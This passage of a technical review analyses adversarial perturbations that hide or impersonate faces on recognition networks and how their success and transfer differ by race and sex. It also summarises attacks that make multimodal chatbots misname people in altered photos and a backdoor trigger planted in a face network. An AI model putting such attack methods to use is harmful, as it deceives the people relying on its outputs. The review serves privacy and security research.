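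For someone who only wants to avoid being recognised, the change needed in the embedding depends on the matching method. Under threshold matching, the embedding has to move away from those of the person's reference photographs until the similarity drops below 0.35, and other people's embeddings don't matter. Under nearest-centroid matching, it only has to be closer to someone else's centroid than to the person's own, so the embedding of someone in a dense group has to move less. The mix of people in the reference collection also matters. Howard and colleagues point out that if a most-wanted list consists mainly of men, men who are not on it are more likely to be misidentified than women. A man who wants a service to misidentify him would benefit from the same imbalance.

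Using a targeted attack to hide someone's identity combines these problems. *Face-Off* did this, but some newer privacy research advises against it. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) says that earlier impersonation methods protect privacy only weakly when judged by whether the user is still recognised. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) adds that an adversary might find the original person by checking the two best matches instead of one. In the illustration, a same-group target makes this worse because the face needs a smaller turn to pass as the target, so it still resembles its owner more.

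### The experiment on FaceNet

Rosenberg and his co-authors drew 50 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild for each of six labels: Black, White, Indian, Asian, female and male. They paired each person, as a source, with the 49 others who had the same label as targets, which gives 2,450 same-group pairs per label. For targets outside the group, they paired each source in the race comparison with 15 people from each of the three other races, or 2,250 pairs per label, and each source in the sex comparison with 50 people of the opposite sex, or 2,500 pairs per label. The total is 28,700 pairs. The design varies race and sex separately, so a target of the same race could be of either sex.

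The team ran Face-Off's targeted attack with three margin values and produced more than 80,000 altered pictures. The surrogate and the victim were both the standard FaceNet, not one of the versions the team later trained on balanced data.

For every label, perturbations were larger on average when the target came from outside the source's group. The researchers compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two samples to have different spreads, and counted p-values below 0.05 as significant. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the reported p-values, assuming each pair contributed one perturbation.

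| Source group | p-value, same-group against different-group targets | Implied difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 2.00 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.30 |
| Male | 6.61 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.29 |
| Asian | 0.0011 | 0.10 |
| White | 0.0018 | 0.09 |
| Black | not reported as significant | – |
| Indian | not reported as significant | – |

A p-value measures how surprising the observed difference would be if there were no real difference, and with thousands of pairs even a slight difference can give a very small p-value. If perturbation norms follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen perturbation towards the opposite sex is larger than one towards the same sex about 58% of the time. For White and Asian sources, this happens about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the tests pooled the pictures from all three margins, the implied differences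 are even smaller.

The p-values may also overstate the certainty, because the test treats the pairs as independent even though the same 50 people appear in many of them. Each source attacks targets both inside and outside the group, so differences between sources partly cancel, but differences between targets do not, and a few people who are unusually easy to impersonate could shift an average. Such people could not easily explain the result for sex, however. If women were easier targets than men, male sources would need smaller perturbations to pass as women, but they needed larger ones.

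The lack of a significant difference for Black and Indian faces is harder to explain than the paper suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the four groups with a significant difference are the largest in their dataset, and that they expected a clearer difference for those groups. But the design gave every race label the same number of pairs, so a group's size in the dataset should have had little effect on the test. If the difference for Black or Indian faces had been as large as the one for White sources, the test would usually have detected it.

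Simple geometry predicts a different pattern. In the measurements by Sarridis and colleagues, Indian and African faces had the largest advantage in similarity within their own group, so a same-group target should reduce the perturbation norm most for Indian and Black sources. The two studies used different networks, and FaceNet may arrange these groups differently. If it doesn't, something besides average distance must have influenced the norms.

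The average perturbation needed also differed significantly between source groups, with no p-value above 3.34 × 10⁻²⁸. White sources had the highest success rate. The final distances between altered faces and their targets differed between source groups too. The paper describes the hypothesis of equal distances as "easily rejected", although the largest p-value was 0.0395, not far below the significance threshold.

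An independent white-box test found a similar pattern. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, attacked VGG-Face, a network that assigns each picture to one of 2,622 celebrities. They measured each perturbation by its root-mean-square size on the 0–255 pixel scale and found that those above about 2 were easy to see. They had young White men impersonate other young White men, young White women, older White men and young Black men. With perturbations of at most 2, the attacks succeeded for 32% of Black targets and around 40% of female or older targets.

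With a stricter limit of 1.5, young White men could pass as one another in 26% of cases, compared with 10% for pairs drawn at random from the whole collection. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a group, because some attackers can impersonate far more people than others. At the limit of 2, the actress Abbie Cornish could pass as 58% of the people in the collection, but the composer A. R. Rahman could pass as only 6.5%. Attackers like Rahman appear only in the random pairs. The group tests also used only young White men as attackers, so they can't show whether Black men are hard for everyone to impersonate or only for White attackers.

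*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which tested models that accept both images and text, also found that attacks succeeded more often between people of the same gender, but it used only ten celebrities.

### Most faces still belonged to their owners

Rosenberg and colleagues then checked which person's centroid was nearest to each altered face. The table shows the percentage of faces that were still nearest to the source's centroid, using perturbations that the team computed and tested on the standard FaceNet. A lower percentage means the attack hid more people.

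| Source group | Same-group target | Different-group target |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Female | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| White | 70.6 | 66.6 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| Black | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| Indian | 89.6 | 86.8 |

Here a target from another group works slightly better for female, White, Asian and Indian sources, and makes almost no difference for male and Black ones. This agrees with the geometry, although the perturbation norms might suggest the opposite. A same-group target requires a smaller perturbation because the embedding has a shorter distance to move, but an embedding that has moved less is also more likely to remain closest to the source identity.

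The differences between source groups are larger than any effect of the target. An altered Indian face still matched its owner almost nine times out of ten, compared with about two times out of three for an Asian face. Indian and Black faces had the highest match rates and are also the two smallest groups in the dataset, which fits the original remark in *Face-Off* that minority identities resist attacks. Asian faces fit it less well, because they are also a minority in the dataset but the attack hid them about as often as White faces.

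These full figures appear only in the long version of the paper. The version published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023 gives just the lowest figure for each kind of target.

It is surprising that a white-box attack should leave most people recognisable. One possible reason is the condition that the attack tries to meet. As the paper prints it, the loss is

$$\max\Big\{0,\;\kappa+\|f(x+\delta)-c_t\|-\max_{y\neq t}\|f(x+\delta)-c_y\|\Big\},$$

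where κ is the margin and $c_y$ is the centroid of person *y*. The last term is the distance to the *farthest* other centroid. With a margin of zero, the loss therefore vanishes as soon as the altered face is nearer to the target than to the least similar person in the collection. To pass as the target under nearest-centroid matching, it would have to be nearer to the target than to the closest other person, who is usually the source.

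The maximum in the formula may be only a notation error. The attack comes from ordinary image classifiers, where a maximum over the other classes is correct because a high score means a good match. For distances, a low value means a good match, so the formula should use a minimum. But if the software implements the formula as written, the attack can stop long before the face passes as its target. In either case, so many faces still matched their original identities that the measured norms can't all be the size of the change needed for a complete impersonation.

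### Do minority faces need stronger or weaker perturbations?

The paper appears to contradict itself about how much perturbation is needed for minority groups. Its introduction says that these groups "require stronger perturbations to successfully obfuscate a face", especially on commercial services, but its overview of the experiments says that impersonation requires a smaller perturbation for minority groups.

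The two statements concern different models. The attack produces the smaller perturbations on FaceNet, where it can follow the gradient and stop once it has met its condition. The statement about stronger perturbations concerns other models, on which the team tested the finished images. Perturbations of majority faces transferred better, and Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is partly because these perturbations have larger norms. A perturbation that is small because the attack on FaceNet succeeded quickly can therefore be too small to fool a different network.

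Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attack on FaceNet yields a perturbation of norm 4 for a Black source and 6 for a White one, and that a commercial service is fooled at a norm of 9 in both cases. The Black user must amplify the perturbation by a factor of 2.25 and the White user by 1.5. The Black user's finished picture fails more often and needs more strengthening, yet both users end up with equally visible changes. Showing that minority faces need stronger final perturbations would require finding the smallest perturbation that fools the service for each face. The experiment instead tried pictures that the team had computed on other models, so the measurements don't fully support the statement in the introduction.

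According to the paper's appendix, perturbations were larger for Asian and White faces and smaller for Black faces, so they were not smaller for every minority. A small perturbation also does not necessarily mean that a face was easy to disguise. The network used for the attack still matched perturbed Black faces to their original identities at one of the highest rates. Perhaps the attack on these faces stopped too early.

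### Race after an untargeted attack

If neighbouring embeddings tend to belong to people of the same race, an attack without a chosen target might often cause a face to be mistaken for someone else of the same race. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues altered photographs of all 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild with LowKey, an untargeted attack that another team developed to protect social media users. A separate classifier that predicts race from a picture changed its prediction for only 8% of the people. In t-SNE plots, the altered and original faces of each race overlapped heavily. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that an altered face is unlikely to leave its demographic group.

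The 8% figure supports this only indirectly, because it comes from a separate race classifier rather than from the position of the embeddings in the recognition system. LowKey computed its perturbations to mislead four recognition networks, not a race classifier, so the classifier's predictions may have stayed the same only because the perturbations hardly affected it. One useful control would be the share of predictions that change between two ordinary photographs of the same person. A breakdown by race would also help, because White people are the largest racial group in the dataset and the average could be low even if the rate were much higher in smaller groups.

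The finding matters more directly for privacy. Software could usually assign the same race to the altered picture as to the original, however the embeddings had changed, so hiding who somebody is does not by itself hide which group they belong to.

### Choosing a target from one's own group

Based on the perturbation norms, Rosenberg and colleagues tentatively advise users who want the most from a system like Face-Off to impersonate somebody of their own race or sex. But they note that the smaller perturbation will transfer less readily to other models, and that the choice of target may reveal the user's group to an adversary.

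The first drawback undermines much of the benefit, since a faint perturbation may do nothing on the platform. The user can amplify it, but that makes it more visible and loses some or all of the benefit. Only an experiment comparing same-group and different-group targets at equal norm on the victim model could show whether any advantage remains.

The second drawback is more serious when a platform passes on only the names or profiles it has matched, without the photograph. If everybody follows the advice, a match with a particular woman reveals that the user is probably a woman, whereas a match with a randomly drawn target would reveal nothing. An adversary who has the photograph learns little from the match, because gender and race usually remain visible in the photograph.

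In the nearest-centroid results, the attack hid female and White sources slightly less often when the target shared their group, which suggests a further drawback to same-group targets. A same-group target is probably the easier choice for somebody who wants to pass as a particular person under a match threshold. In the same experiment, a target from another group was slightly better for avoiding recognition, though it required a somewhat larger perturbation.

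## Do perturbations of minority faces transfer worse?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues remarked that perturbations of some minority faces did not transfer to commercial services. Later studies have measured success by race and gender. Three of them found lower success for Black faces, but their results differ for other groups, and none fully separates failed transfer from the other ways an attack can fail.

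### What counts as failed transfer

A perturbation fails to transfer when it fools the surrogate but not the victim. For people in group *g* and perturbations of norm ε, the transfer rate is

$$T_g(\varepsilon)=\Pr(\text{victim fooled}\mid\text{surrogate fooled},\ \|\delta\|=\varepsilon).$$

The claim to test is that perturbations transfer less often for groups with few identities in the training data. The perturbations must have the same norm across groups, because Face-Off found that larger perturbations transfer better.

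Most studies report a simpler figure, the share of all altered pictures that fool the victim. This share can differ between groups even when their transfer rates are equal. Suppose an attack fools the surrogate with 900 of 1,000 pictures of White people and 300 of 1,000 pictures of Black people, and that half of the successful pictures in each group, and no others, also fool the victim. The share is then 45% for White faces and 15% for Black faces, although the transfer rate is 50% for both. The gap arises because fewer of the altered pictures of Black people fooled the surrogate.

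Some attacks also appear to succeed for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. A system sometimes fails to match two unaltered photographs of the same person, and sometimes matches photographs of two strangers. False matches are more common in groups whose embeddings lie close together, so targeted attacks within such a group will seem to succeed more often than they do. A good test therefore includes unaltered photographs as a control.

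A minority face can be the source or the target of an attack. Transfer helps people who perturb their own photographs to avoid being recognized, but it harms people whom an attacker wants to impersonate. The remark in *Face-Off* is about "perturbing particular identities", which suggests that it refers to source faces.

### Open networks and commercial services

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the largest comparison by group. They tested the targeted perturbations they had computed on FaceNet against four other open networks (OpenFace, DeepFace, ArcFace and VGGFace) and three services (Face++, Rekognition and Azure). They also sent the services pictures altered with LowKey, the untargeted attack.

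On the open networks, perturbations of majority faces transferred better than those of minority faces. The trends resembled those on FaceNet, where White faces had the highest success rate. The team counted a targeted attack as successful if the altered face matched its intended target, and plotted success against the match threshold. When source and target belong to the same group, accidental matches should raise success rates for the compact minority groups, so the finding that White faces did better is somewhat more convincing.

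Rosenberg and colleagues also found large differences by race on the commercial services. In the abstract of the paper's first version, from August 2021, they put the gap in average success on Face++ at up to 20 percentage points, without saying which groups differ by that much or under which attack.

Much of the gap on Face++ could have existed before the pictures reached the service. On the standard FaceNet, the surrogate on which the team computed the targeted perturbations, the attack hid about a third of Asian faces but only a tenth of Indian ones when the target belonged to the same group, a gap of 23 points. This gap can't simply be subtracted from the one on Face++ because the two are based on different measures of success.

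The perturbation norms were also unequal. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the racial differences on commercial services to the larger perturbations of Asian and White faces. If they are right, some or all of the gap would disappear with equal norms.

However, the norms come from the targeted attack on FaceNet, but they use them to explain differences in untargeted pictures, which they made with LowKey on other surrogates. They don't report norms by group for LowKey. Unequal norms may therefore explain the targeted results, but we can't tell from these measurements whether they explain the untargeted ones.

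The results on Azure are also hard to interpret. The team reports that "confidence in impersonation" was generally higher for White faces, lower for Black faces and slightly higher for women than for men. But an untargeted attack doesn't try to impersonate anyone, so it is unclear what this score measures. If it compares the altered picture with another photograph of the same person, higher confidence means the service still recognises that person, so LowKey protected White faces less well.

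The order of the groups also changes between tests. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups that do worst on the surrogate do not always do worst on other models, and perturbation strength affects this. Asian people are a minority in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the team's test set, but are grouped with White people in the norm-based explanation of results on the commercial services. Women are also a minority in LFW, but they do not consistently do worse than men.

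### From one FaceNet to another

An appendix to the long version of the paper has figures that are closer to a transfer rate as defined. The team retrained FaceNet on two smaller collections, one with equal numbers of people from each race and one with equal numbers of women and men. They computed targeted perturbations on these networks and tested the altered faces on the standard FaceNet. The table gives the percentage of altered faces that were no longer nearest to the source's centroid when the target came from the source's own group.

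| Source group | Race-balanced surrogate | Standard FaceNet | Sex-balanced surrogate | Standard FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 9.1 | 2.4 | 13.1 | 0.4 |
| Female | 11.5 | 5.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| White | 10.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 1.0 |
| Asian | 16.4 | 0.9 | 24.6 | 0.1 |
| Black | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Indian | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Transfer failed almost completely for every group. In the best case, perturbations made with the race-balanced surrogate hid only 5% of women's faces. The few successes were due to the perturbations, because the standard FaceNet identified every unaltered photograph correctly.

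The attack hid Asian faces more often than White ones on both surrogates but less often on the standard network, as we would expect if transfer failed. When the targets came from another group, the rates on the standard network were 1.8% and 1.9% for White faces and 0.9% and 1.0% for Asian ones. On a third surrogate, trained with a method meant to even out errors between people, the rates for same-group targets were 2.6% for White faces and 0.2% for Asian ones. The direction is consistent, but such low rates depend on very few pictures. The 0.1% in the table would correspond to one picture out of about 1,560. The team does not compare the groups at equal norm here either.

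The same table provides almost no information about transfer for Black faces. None of the perturbations worked on the standard FaceNet, but almost none had worked on the surrogates either, so there was hardly anything to transfer. Someone who saw only the victim's results would probably conclude that Black faces resist transfer.

Women are a minority in LFW, but their perturbations transferred more often than men's in absolute terms. Women's perturbations also transferred more often as a share of successes on the surrogate, at 44% against 27% for men with the race-balanced surrogate and about 5% against 3% with the sex-balanced one.

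### Mostly White and mostly non-White collections

Unlike Rosenberg's team, Kim and colleagues set the same limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm for every picture. They ran a standard untargeted attack on photographs from LFW and FairFace, because the starting picture affects the success of a targeted attack. They report that more than 75% of the pictures show Caucasian people in LFW and non-Caucasian people in FairFace.

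| Norm limit | Collection | Fooled the surrogate | Fooled the second model | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | LFW | 26.4% | 6.3% | 24% |
| 0.25 | FairFace | 89.9% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.75 | LFW | 99.8% | 87.6% | 88% |
| 0.75 | FairFace | 99.8% | 5.3% | 5% |

The last column equals the transfer rate if every picture that fooled the second model had also fooled the surrogate.

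At the larger norm limit, the attack succeeded equally often on the surrogate in both collections, but almost nine in ten LFW pictures transferred and only one in twenty FairFace pictures did. Neither the norm limit nor success on the surrogate can explain this difference. At the smaller limit, the FairFace pictures were much easier to attack on the surrogate and still transferred less often. They therefore did not resist perturbation in general, but the perturbations that fooled the surrogate had little effect on the other model.

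This is the clearest example of failed transfer in the literature on faces, but it compares collections of photos rather than racial groups. LFW contains mostly photos of well-known adults, while FairFace includes children under ten and differs in image quality. Kim and colleagues believe that the two models represent rare kinds of faces differently, but their comparison does not show which kind of rarity matters.

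A rough calculation shows that race cannot be the whole explanation. If LFW is 75% White, at least 83% of its White faces must have transferred to give an overall rate of 87.6%, even if every non-White face transferred. About 19% of the FairFace test photographs show White people. If these had transferred at the same rate, FairFace's overall rate would have been at least 16%, instead of the actual 5.3%, even if no perturbation of a non-White face had worked.

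White faces in FairFace must therefore have transferred far worse than White faces in LFW. At most 28% of the White faces in FairFace can have transferred, since a higher rate would have pushed the overall rate above 5.3% even if no other faces had transferred. This conclusion does not depend much on the composition of LFW. Elsewhere in the paper, an automatic classifier labelled only about a third of LFW's pictures as White, and with that share the minimum for FairFace would still be about 12%. Non-White faces may well transfer worse than White ones within FairFace, but a single figure for the whole collection cannot show this.

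### Generated faces

The main attack by Kim and colleagues generates a new face instead of altering a photograph, so perturbation norms do not apply. A person would not mistake the generated face for the target, but a recognition system matches the two. The face has a chosen attribute that the target lacks, so a face that looks male might pass as a particular woman. The results are still relevant to transfer because the team designed the faces on one network and then tried them on others.

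On Amazon's Rekognition, 48% of the male and 24% of the female generated faces passed as their targets when the targets came from LFW, compared with 0.01% and zero when they came from FairFace. Adapting the attack using similarity scores from Rekognition raised the success rates to 91% and 86% for LFW, and to 94% and 91% for FairFace.

So the people in FairFace were no harder to impersonate on Rekognition once the attacker had information about the service. The surrogate had poorly predicted how the service would treat them, possibly because the photographs were difficult, but the photographs did not make impersonation impossible.

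The team also varied the race of the generated face. The table shows success rates in percent on the surrogate and on a second open network. It also shows the results of a separate test on Rekognition, with celebrity targets and no scores from the service.

| Generated face | LFW, surrogate | LFW, second network | FairFace, surrogate | FairFace, second network | Celebrities, Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
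| White | 99.7 | 98.6 | 94.1 | 47.1 | 62.8 |
| Black | 96.4 | 77.5 | 90.8 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Asian | 83.5 | 68.0 | 90.2 | 47.0 | 35.6 |

Attacks using Black faces transferred less well than those using White faces in all three tests. The difference was large on Rekognition, but it disappeared when the team used the service's scores, which raised success to 98–99% for all three races. The generator could therefore produce Black faces that passed as their targets.

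Perturbations of Asian faces transferred worse than those of White faces with LFW targets and on Rekognition, but equally well with FairFace targets. For White faces, switching from LFW to FairFace targets reduced success by more than 50 points, more than any difference between races in the table. Like the calculation above, this indicates that something about the FairFace photographs other than race makes transfer harder.

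The targets also differ between rows, because the paper counts success only against targets who lack the generated attribute. White faces had to pass as people labelled non-White, and Black faces as people labelled non-Black. The results therefore concern the race of the face shown, which corresponds most closely to the source. They give no sign that minority targets are especially hard to reach, because the White faces had only targets labelled non-White and did best or equal best. However, some of those targets in LFW were probably White, because the labels come from the classifier that found so few White people in that dataset.

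Transfer rates show no stable pattern by gender. Generated male faces transferred to Rekognition twice as often as female ones when the targets came from LFW, but female faces transferred more often when the targets were celebrities (33% versus 24%).

### Ten public figures and four chatbots

People increasingly ask general-purpose AI models, rather than face recognition software, who is in a picture. In May 2026, an ETH Zurich team's paper, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested whether perturbations can mislead these models. The team altered a photograph of each of ten public figures towards each of the other nine, producing 90 pictures. The surrogates were public versions of CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in a shared embedding space. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale, so the limit was the same for every group.

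The team asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus to name the person in each picture. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people. The attack produced the intended name in 22% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 84% to 96% of cases, the models failed to name the person actually shown.

The comparison by race used three White, three Black and two South Asian celebrities, with results averaged over the four models. The success rate of targeted attacks was 62% within the White group and 62% within the South Asian group, but at most 29% in every pairing that involved Black celebrities, as sources or targets. This is the only one of these studies that reports lower success for Black people in both roles.

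Gender cannot explain the gap between the White group (Elon Musk, Donald Trump and Taylor Swift) and the Black group (Kanye West, Samuel L. Jackson and Beyoncé), because each has two men and one woman. Attacks did work better between people of the same gender. Men were easier targets than women whatever the gender of the source, and attacks from a man to a woman had the lowest success rate, 23%.

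The two South Asian celebrities, Deepika Padukone and Shah Rukh Khan, form only two pairs, so with one answer per model the 62% would mean five successes out of eight. Each person also appears in only one source photograph, so the effect of race can't be separated from that of the picture. The ETH team considers the racial groups too small for statistically meaningful conclusions and names pose, facial angle, image composition and skin tone as possible confounders.

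The racial breakdown also calls for caution because it gives success on the chatbots but not on the CLIP surrogates. Some perturbations may therefore have failed before transfer. A chatbot also has to name the target, which depends on how well it can recognize that celebrity. Success depends heavily on the size of the perturbation as well. With half the pixel limit, targeted attacks almost never worked on any model, and the racial breakdown exists for only one size.

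Although the attack seldom produced the chosen name for Black celebrities, it hid most of them from two of the four models, which is what a user of *Face-Off* would want. Black celebrities are the source in 27 of the 90 pictures. Grok and Llama each still named the right person in only four pictures, so even if all four showed Black celebrities, the attack hid at least 23 of the 27 from each model. Gemini named the right person in 14 pictures, so the same reasoning guarantees only 13 of 27. In *Face-Off*'s own tests, pictures of Barack Obama and Morgan Freeman had similarly defeated two commercial services.

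### Group comparisons that do not measure transfer

One recent attack on face networks worked almost equally well on all racial groups. In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) study backdoors, which an attacker builds into a network before others use it. They retrained a network so that a visible trigger, such as thickened eyebrows, would make any classifier built on it give an answer the attacker had chosen. When the classifier predicted race and the chosen answer was "White", the trigger produced that answer for between 99.08% and 99.74% of the faces in each of the four other groups.

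This result is not evidence against unequal transfer. The attacker tampered with the network the victim uses, so the attack does not depend on two separately trained models responding alike. The trigger is made the same way for every face, whereas a perturbation has to suit a particular picture. The classifier also predicts race rather than identity. Success this close to 100% would leave little room for a difference between groups, and Chen and colleagues tested only one target category.

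Perturbations can also differ in visibility. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 2021 master's thesis by S. Qin, who found that the visibility of perturbations from Fawkes, another privacy tool, differed for certain groups when compared by skin tone. This difference matters to users, but it doesn't establish how well the perturbations transfer, since more visible ones may transfer better or worse.

### For whom the pattern holds

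The evidence is strongest for Black faces. Attacks did worse with Black faces than with White faces when they used FaceNet perturbations, generated faces on Rekognition, and CLIP perturbations on chatbots. Because the attacks, surrogates and victims differed, a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain all three results. It is much less certain that the attacks failed at the transfer step. The FaceNet perturbations had unequal norms and often failed on the surrogate, the generated faces had no norm to equalise, and the chatbot test included only three Black people.

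For Asian faces, the transfers between versions of FaceNet suggest a disadvantage, but perturbations of the generated Asian faces worked as well as those of White ones with FairFace targets. The evidence on South Asian faces is contradictory. Indian faces were the hardest to hide in the white-box test on FaceNet, but perturbations of the two South Asian film stars worked as well on the chatbots as those of the White celebrities. Women show no consistent disadvantage, although they are a minority in LFW. The claim that perturbations of Black faces transfer worse is therefore much better supported than the same claim about minority faces in general.

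None of these studies combined perturbations of equal norm, photographs of similar quality from each group, success rates on both the surrogate and the victim, and a control of unaltered photographs. An experiment that did so would settle the matter and would not be difficult, because RFW already supplies labelled faces from four groups and many open networks could serve as surrogates and victims.

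## How biased training data could make perturbations fail

Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggested that biased training data might explain why some perturbations did not transfer, but they did not describe a mechanism. Kim and colleagues came closer to one when they argued that two networks "do not share similar metric spaces" around faces that are rare in the training data. Written out in full, the explanation has four steps:

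1. The surrogate and the victim both learned from collections with few people from a certain group.
2. Each network therefore represents faces from that group poorly, and in its own way.
3. A perturbation computed on the surrogate exploits the peculiar way in which the surrogate represents such a face.
4. The victim does not share this peculiarity, so the perturbation has little effect on it.

The shortage of minority people in public face datasets is well documented. The explanation also depends on networks representing each minority face in its own way, and there is much less evidence for that.

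### What the training collections contain

The racial shares in this table come from *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the RFW test set. The sizes come from *WebFace260M* (2021), which introduced a larger collection.

| Collection | People | Images | Caucasian | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,000 | 0.5 million | 84.5% | 11.3% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
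| VGGFace2 | 9,000 | 3.3 million | 74.2% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | 10 million | 76.3% | 14.5% | 6.6% | 2.6% |

All five of Face-Off's surrogates were trained on VGGFace2 or CASIA, so the shortage applies to them, though its exact size is less certain. Kim's team sorted VGGFace2 using a published set of labels and found 2.14 million images of White people, 157,000 of Black people and 115,000 of Asian people. Black people account for 6.5% of these images, less than half the share that Wang's team reports.

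The shares in the table also seem to be shares of photographs, whereas the explanation is about people. A race-balanced version of VGGFace2 allows a rough check, because Rosenberg and colleagues built it by removing people until 307 remained in each racial subgroup. The smallest subgroup therefore probably had about 307 of the original 8,631 people, or 3.6%, which is close to the Indian share in the table.

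Some face datasets are racially balanced by design. BUPT-Balancedface has 7,000 people from each of four racial groups. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) used it for their experiments in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*.

Kim and colleagues support their explanation by noting that more than 75% of the images in MS1MV3, a descendant of MS-Celeb-1M, show Caucasian people. But the open recognition networks in their paper were trained on other datasets, Glint360k and parts of WebFace, so they are assuming that these have a similar racial make-up.

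It also matters whether "few" means a small share or a small number. If the shares in the table hold for people as well as photographs, MS-Celeb-1M contains about 14,500 people of African descent, more than the roughly 8,450 White people in CASIA. If a small share causes the problem, Black faces should be at a disadvantage in networks trained on either collection. If a small number causes it, a network trained on MS-Celeb-1M should represent Black faces about as well as one trained on CASIA represents White faces.

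### From few people to peculiar embeddings

A network learns to tell people apart by comparing them, and the number of possible pairs within a group grows with the square of the group's size. CASIA's 8,450 or so White people form about 36 million pairs, while its 160 or so Indian people form fewer than 13,000. To separate millions of pairs, a network has to find features that reliably distinguish White people from one another. Many different sets of features could separate 13,000 pairs, and which set a network learns may depend on its architecture, random starting point and the particular people in its training data. Two networks could therefore separate the same Indian faces by different features.

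This would explain why perturbations fail. An attack follows the surrogate's gradient, so it changes whatever the surrogate responds to most strongly, whether or not other networks respond to it. If the surrogate distinguishes two people by an accidental detail of their photographs, the easiest way to make it mistake one for the other is to alter that detail.

Experiments confirm that training data strongly affect how well a network recognises faces from each group. Gwilliam and colleagues trained four kinds of network on one racial group at a time, and the choice of group affected accuracy more than the kind of network did. However, a group's share of the data poorly predicts how well a network recognises its members. The table shows the accuracy Wang and colleagues measured on difficult pairs of photographs from RFW.

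| Network | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, trained on CASIA | 92.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| VGGFace2 network | 89.9% | 86.1% | 84.9% | 83.4% |

White faces have the largest share of the training data and the highest accuracy, as the explanation predicts. Among the other groups, however, the smaller a group's share of VGGFace2, the more accurate the VGGFace2 network was on it. Indian faces are the rarest in both collections, yet both networks recognised them better than Asian or African faces. Perhaps what a network learns from White faces helps more with Indian faces than with African ones. In that case, the number of people from a group would matter less than how well the whole collection covers the features that distinguish its members.

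Poor transfer is also hard to explain by rarity alone, because the evidence for it is strongest for Black faces, the largest minority in all three collections. If rarity alone determined how well perturbations transfer, those of Black faces should transfer best among the three groups and those of Indian faces worst.

Low accuracy also doesn't show that networks err in different ways. Two inaccurate networks can confuse the same pairs of people, and perturbations may then transfer very well between them. Public face datasets consist largely of celebrities, and many people appear in more than one. When Wang and colleagues assembled RFW from MS-Celeb-1M, they had to remove people who also appeared in CASIA or VGGFace2. Networks that learned from the same few minority celebrities may make the same errors.

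### Bias in the surrogate, the victim or both

A simple approximation helps to separate the possible causes. Let $D_f(x)$ be the distance between a picture's embedding and the source's centroid on the surrogate *f*, and $D_g(x)$ the corresponding distance on the victim *g*. Suppose the attacker adds a small perturbation of norm ε in the direction that increases $D_f$ fastest. The distance on the victim then changes by about

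$$\Delta D_g \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla D_g(x)\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\|\nabla D_g(x)\|$ measures how steeply the victim's distance responds to changes in the pixels, and θ is the angle between the two networks' directions of fastest increase. A perturbation can therefore have little effect because it is small, because the victim responds weakly, or because the two networks respond to different changes. The training-data explanation is about the last of these, so it predicts a smaller cos θ for minority faces.

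Perturbations transfer between networks only because the networks learn to respond to many of the same changes. A 160 by 160 pixel image with three colour channels has 76,800 values, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size is typically about 0.004, so a perturbation would be unlikely to transfer by chance. The networks' responses could plausibly overlap less for kinds of faces that were rare in their training data.

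Face-Off's remark blames the data of both the surrogate and the victim, but bias in either one alone would have different consequences.

| Which network learned from few people in the group | Expected result for that group | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only | Perturbations fail on all victims that represent the group well | A surrogate that learned from many such people |
| Victim only | Altered faces match the wrong people more often, but also still match their owners more often | A different victim |
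| Both, from different people | Perturbations fail, even between two biased networks | More people from the group in both collections |
| Both, from largely the same people | Perturbations transfer, because the networks share their peculiarities | Nothing needs to change |

A biased victim network places many members of the minority group close together, which could help or hinder an attack. An altered face can easily match a stranger in the group. But even if the perturbation gives the face the features of another group member, its embedding may stay close enough to the owner's to match under the usual threshold. The attack would therefore look more successful in an experiment that counts false matches to strangers than in one that counts people who escape recognition.

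Commercial services keep their training data private, but their accuracy on different groups hints at what the data contain. Wang's team tested four services on RFW. Microsoft's was 11.8 percentage points less accurate on African faces than on Caucasian ones, and 7.9 points less accurate on Asian faces. Amazon's gaps were 4.2 points for African faces and 5.6 for Asian ones. Face++, a Chinese service, had a gap of 6.4 points for African faces but only 1.4 for Asian ones. Baidu's service, also Chinese, was more accurate on Asian faces than on Caucasian ones.

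These differences suggest that the Chinese companies trained on more Asian faces, although accuracy can differ for other reasons and the services have probably changed since 2018. If the victim's training data caused the failures, perturbations of White and Asian faces should differ less in how well they transfer to Face++ than to Microsoft's service. If the surrogate's training data caused them, perturbations of Asian faces should transfer poorly to both.

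### Face-Off's transfer inequality

The approximation with cos θ holds only for small perturbations. *Face-Off* contains an inequality that covers perturbations of any size. Let α again be the amplification factor, and $c_f$ and $c_g$ the source's centroids on the surrogate and the victim. The perturbation moves the picture away from the source's centroid on the surrogate by

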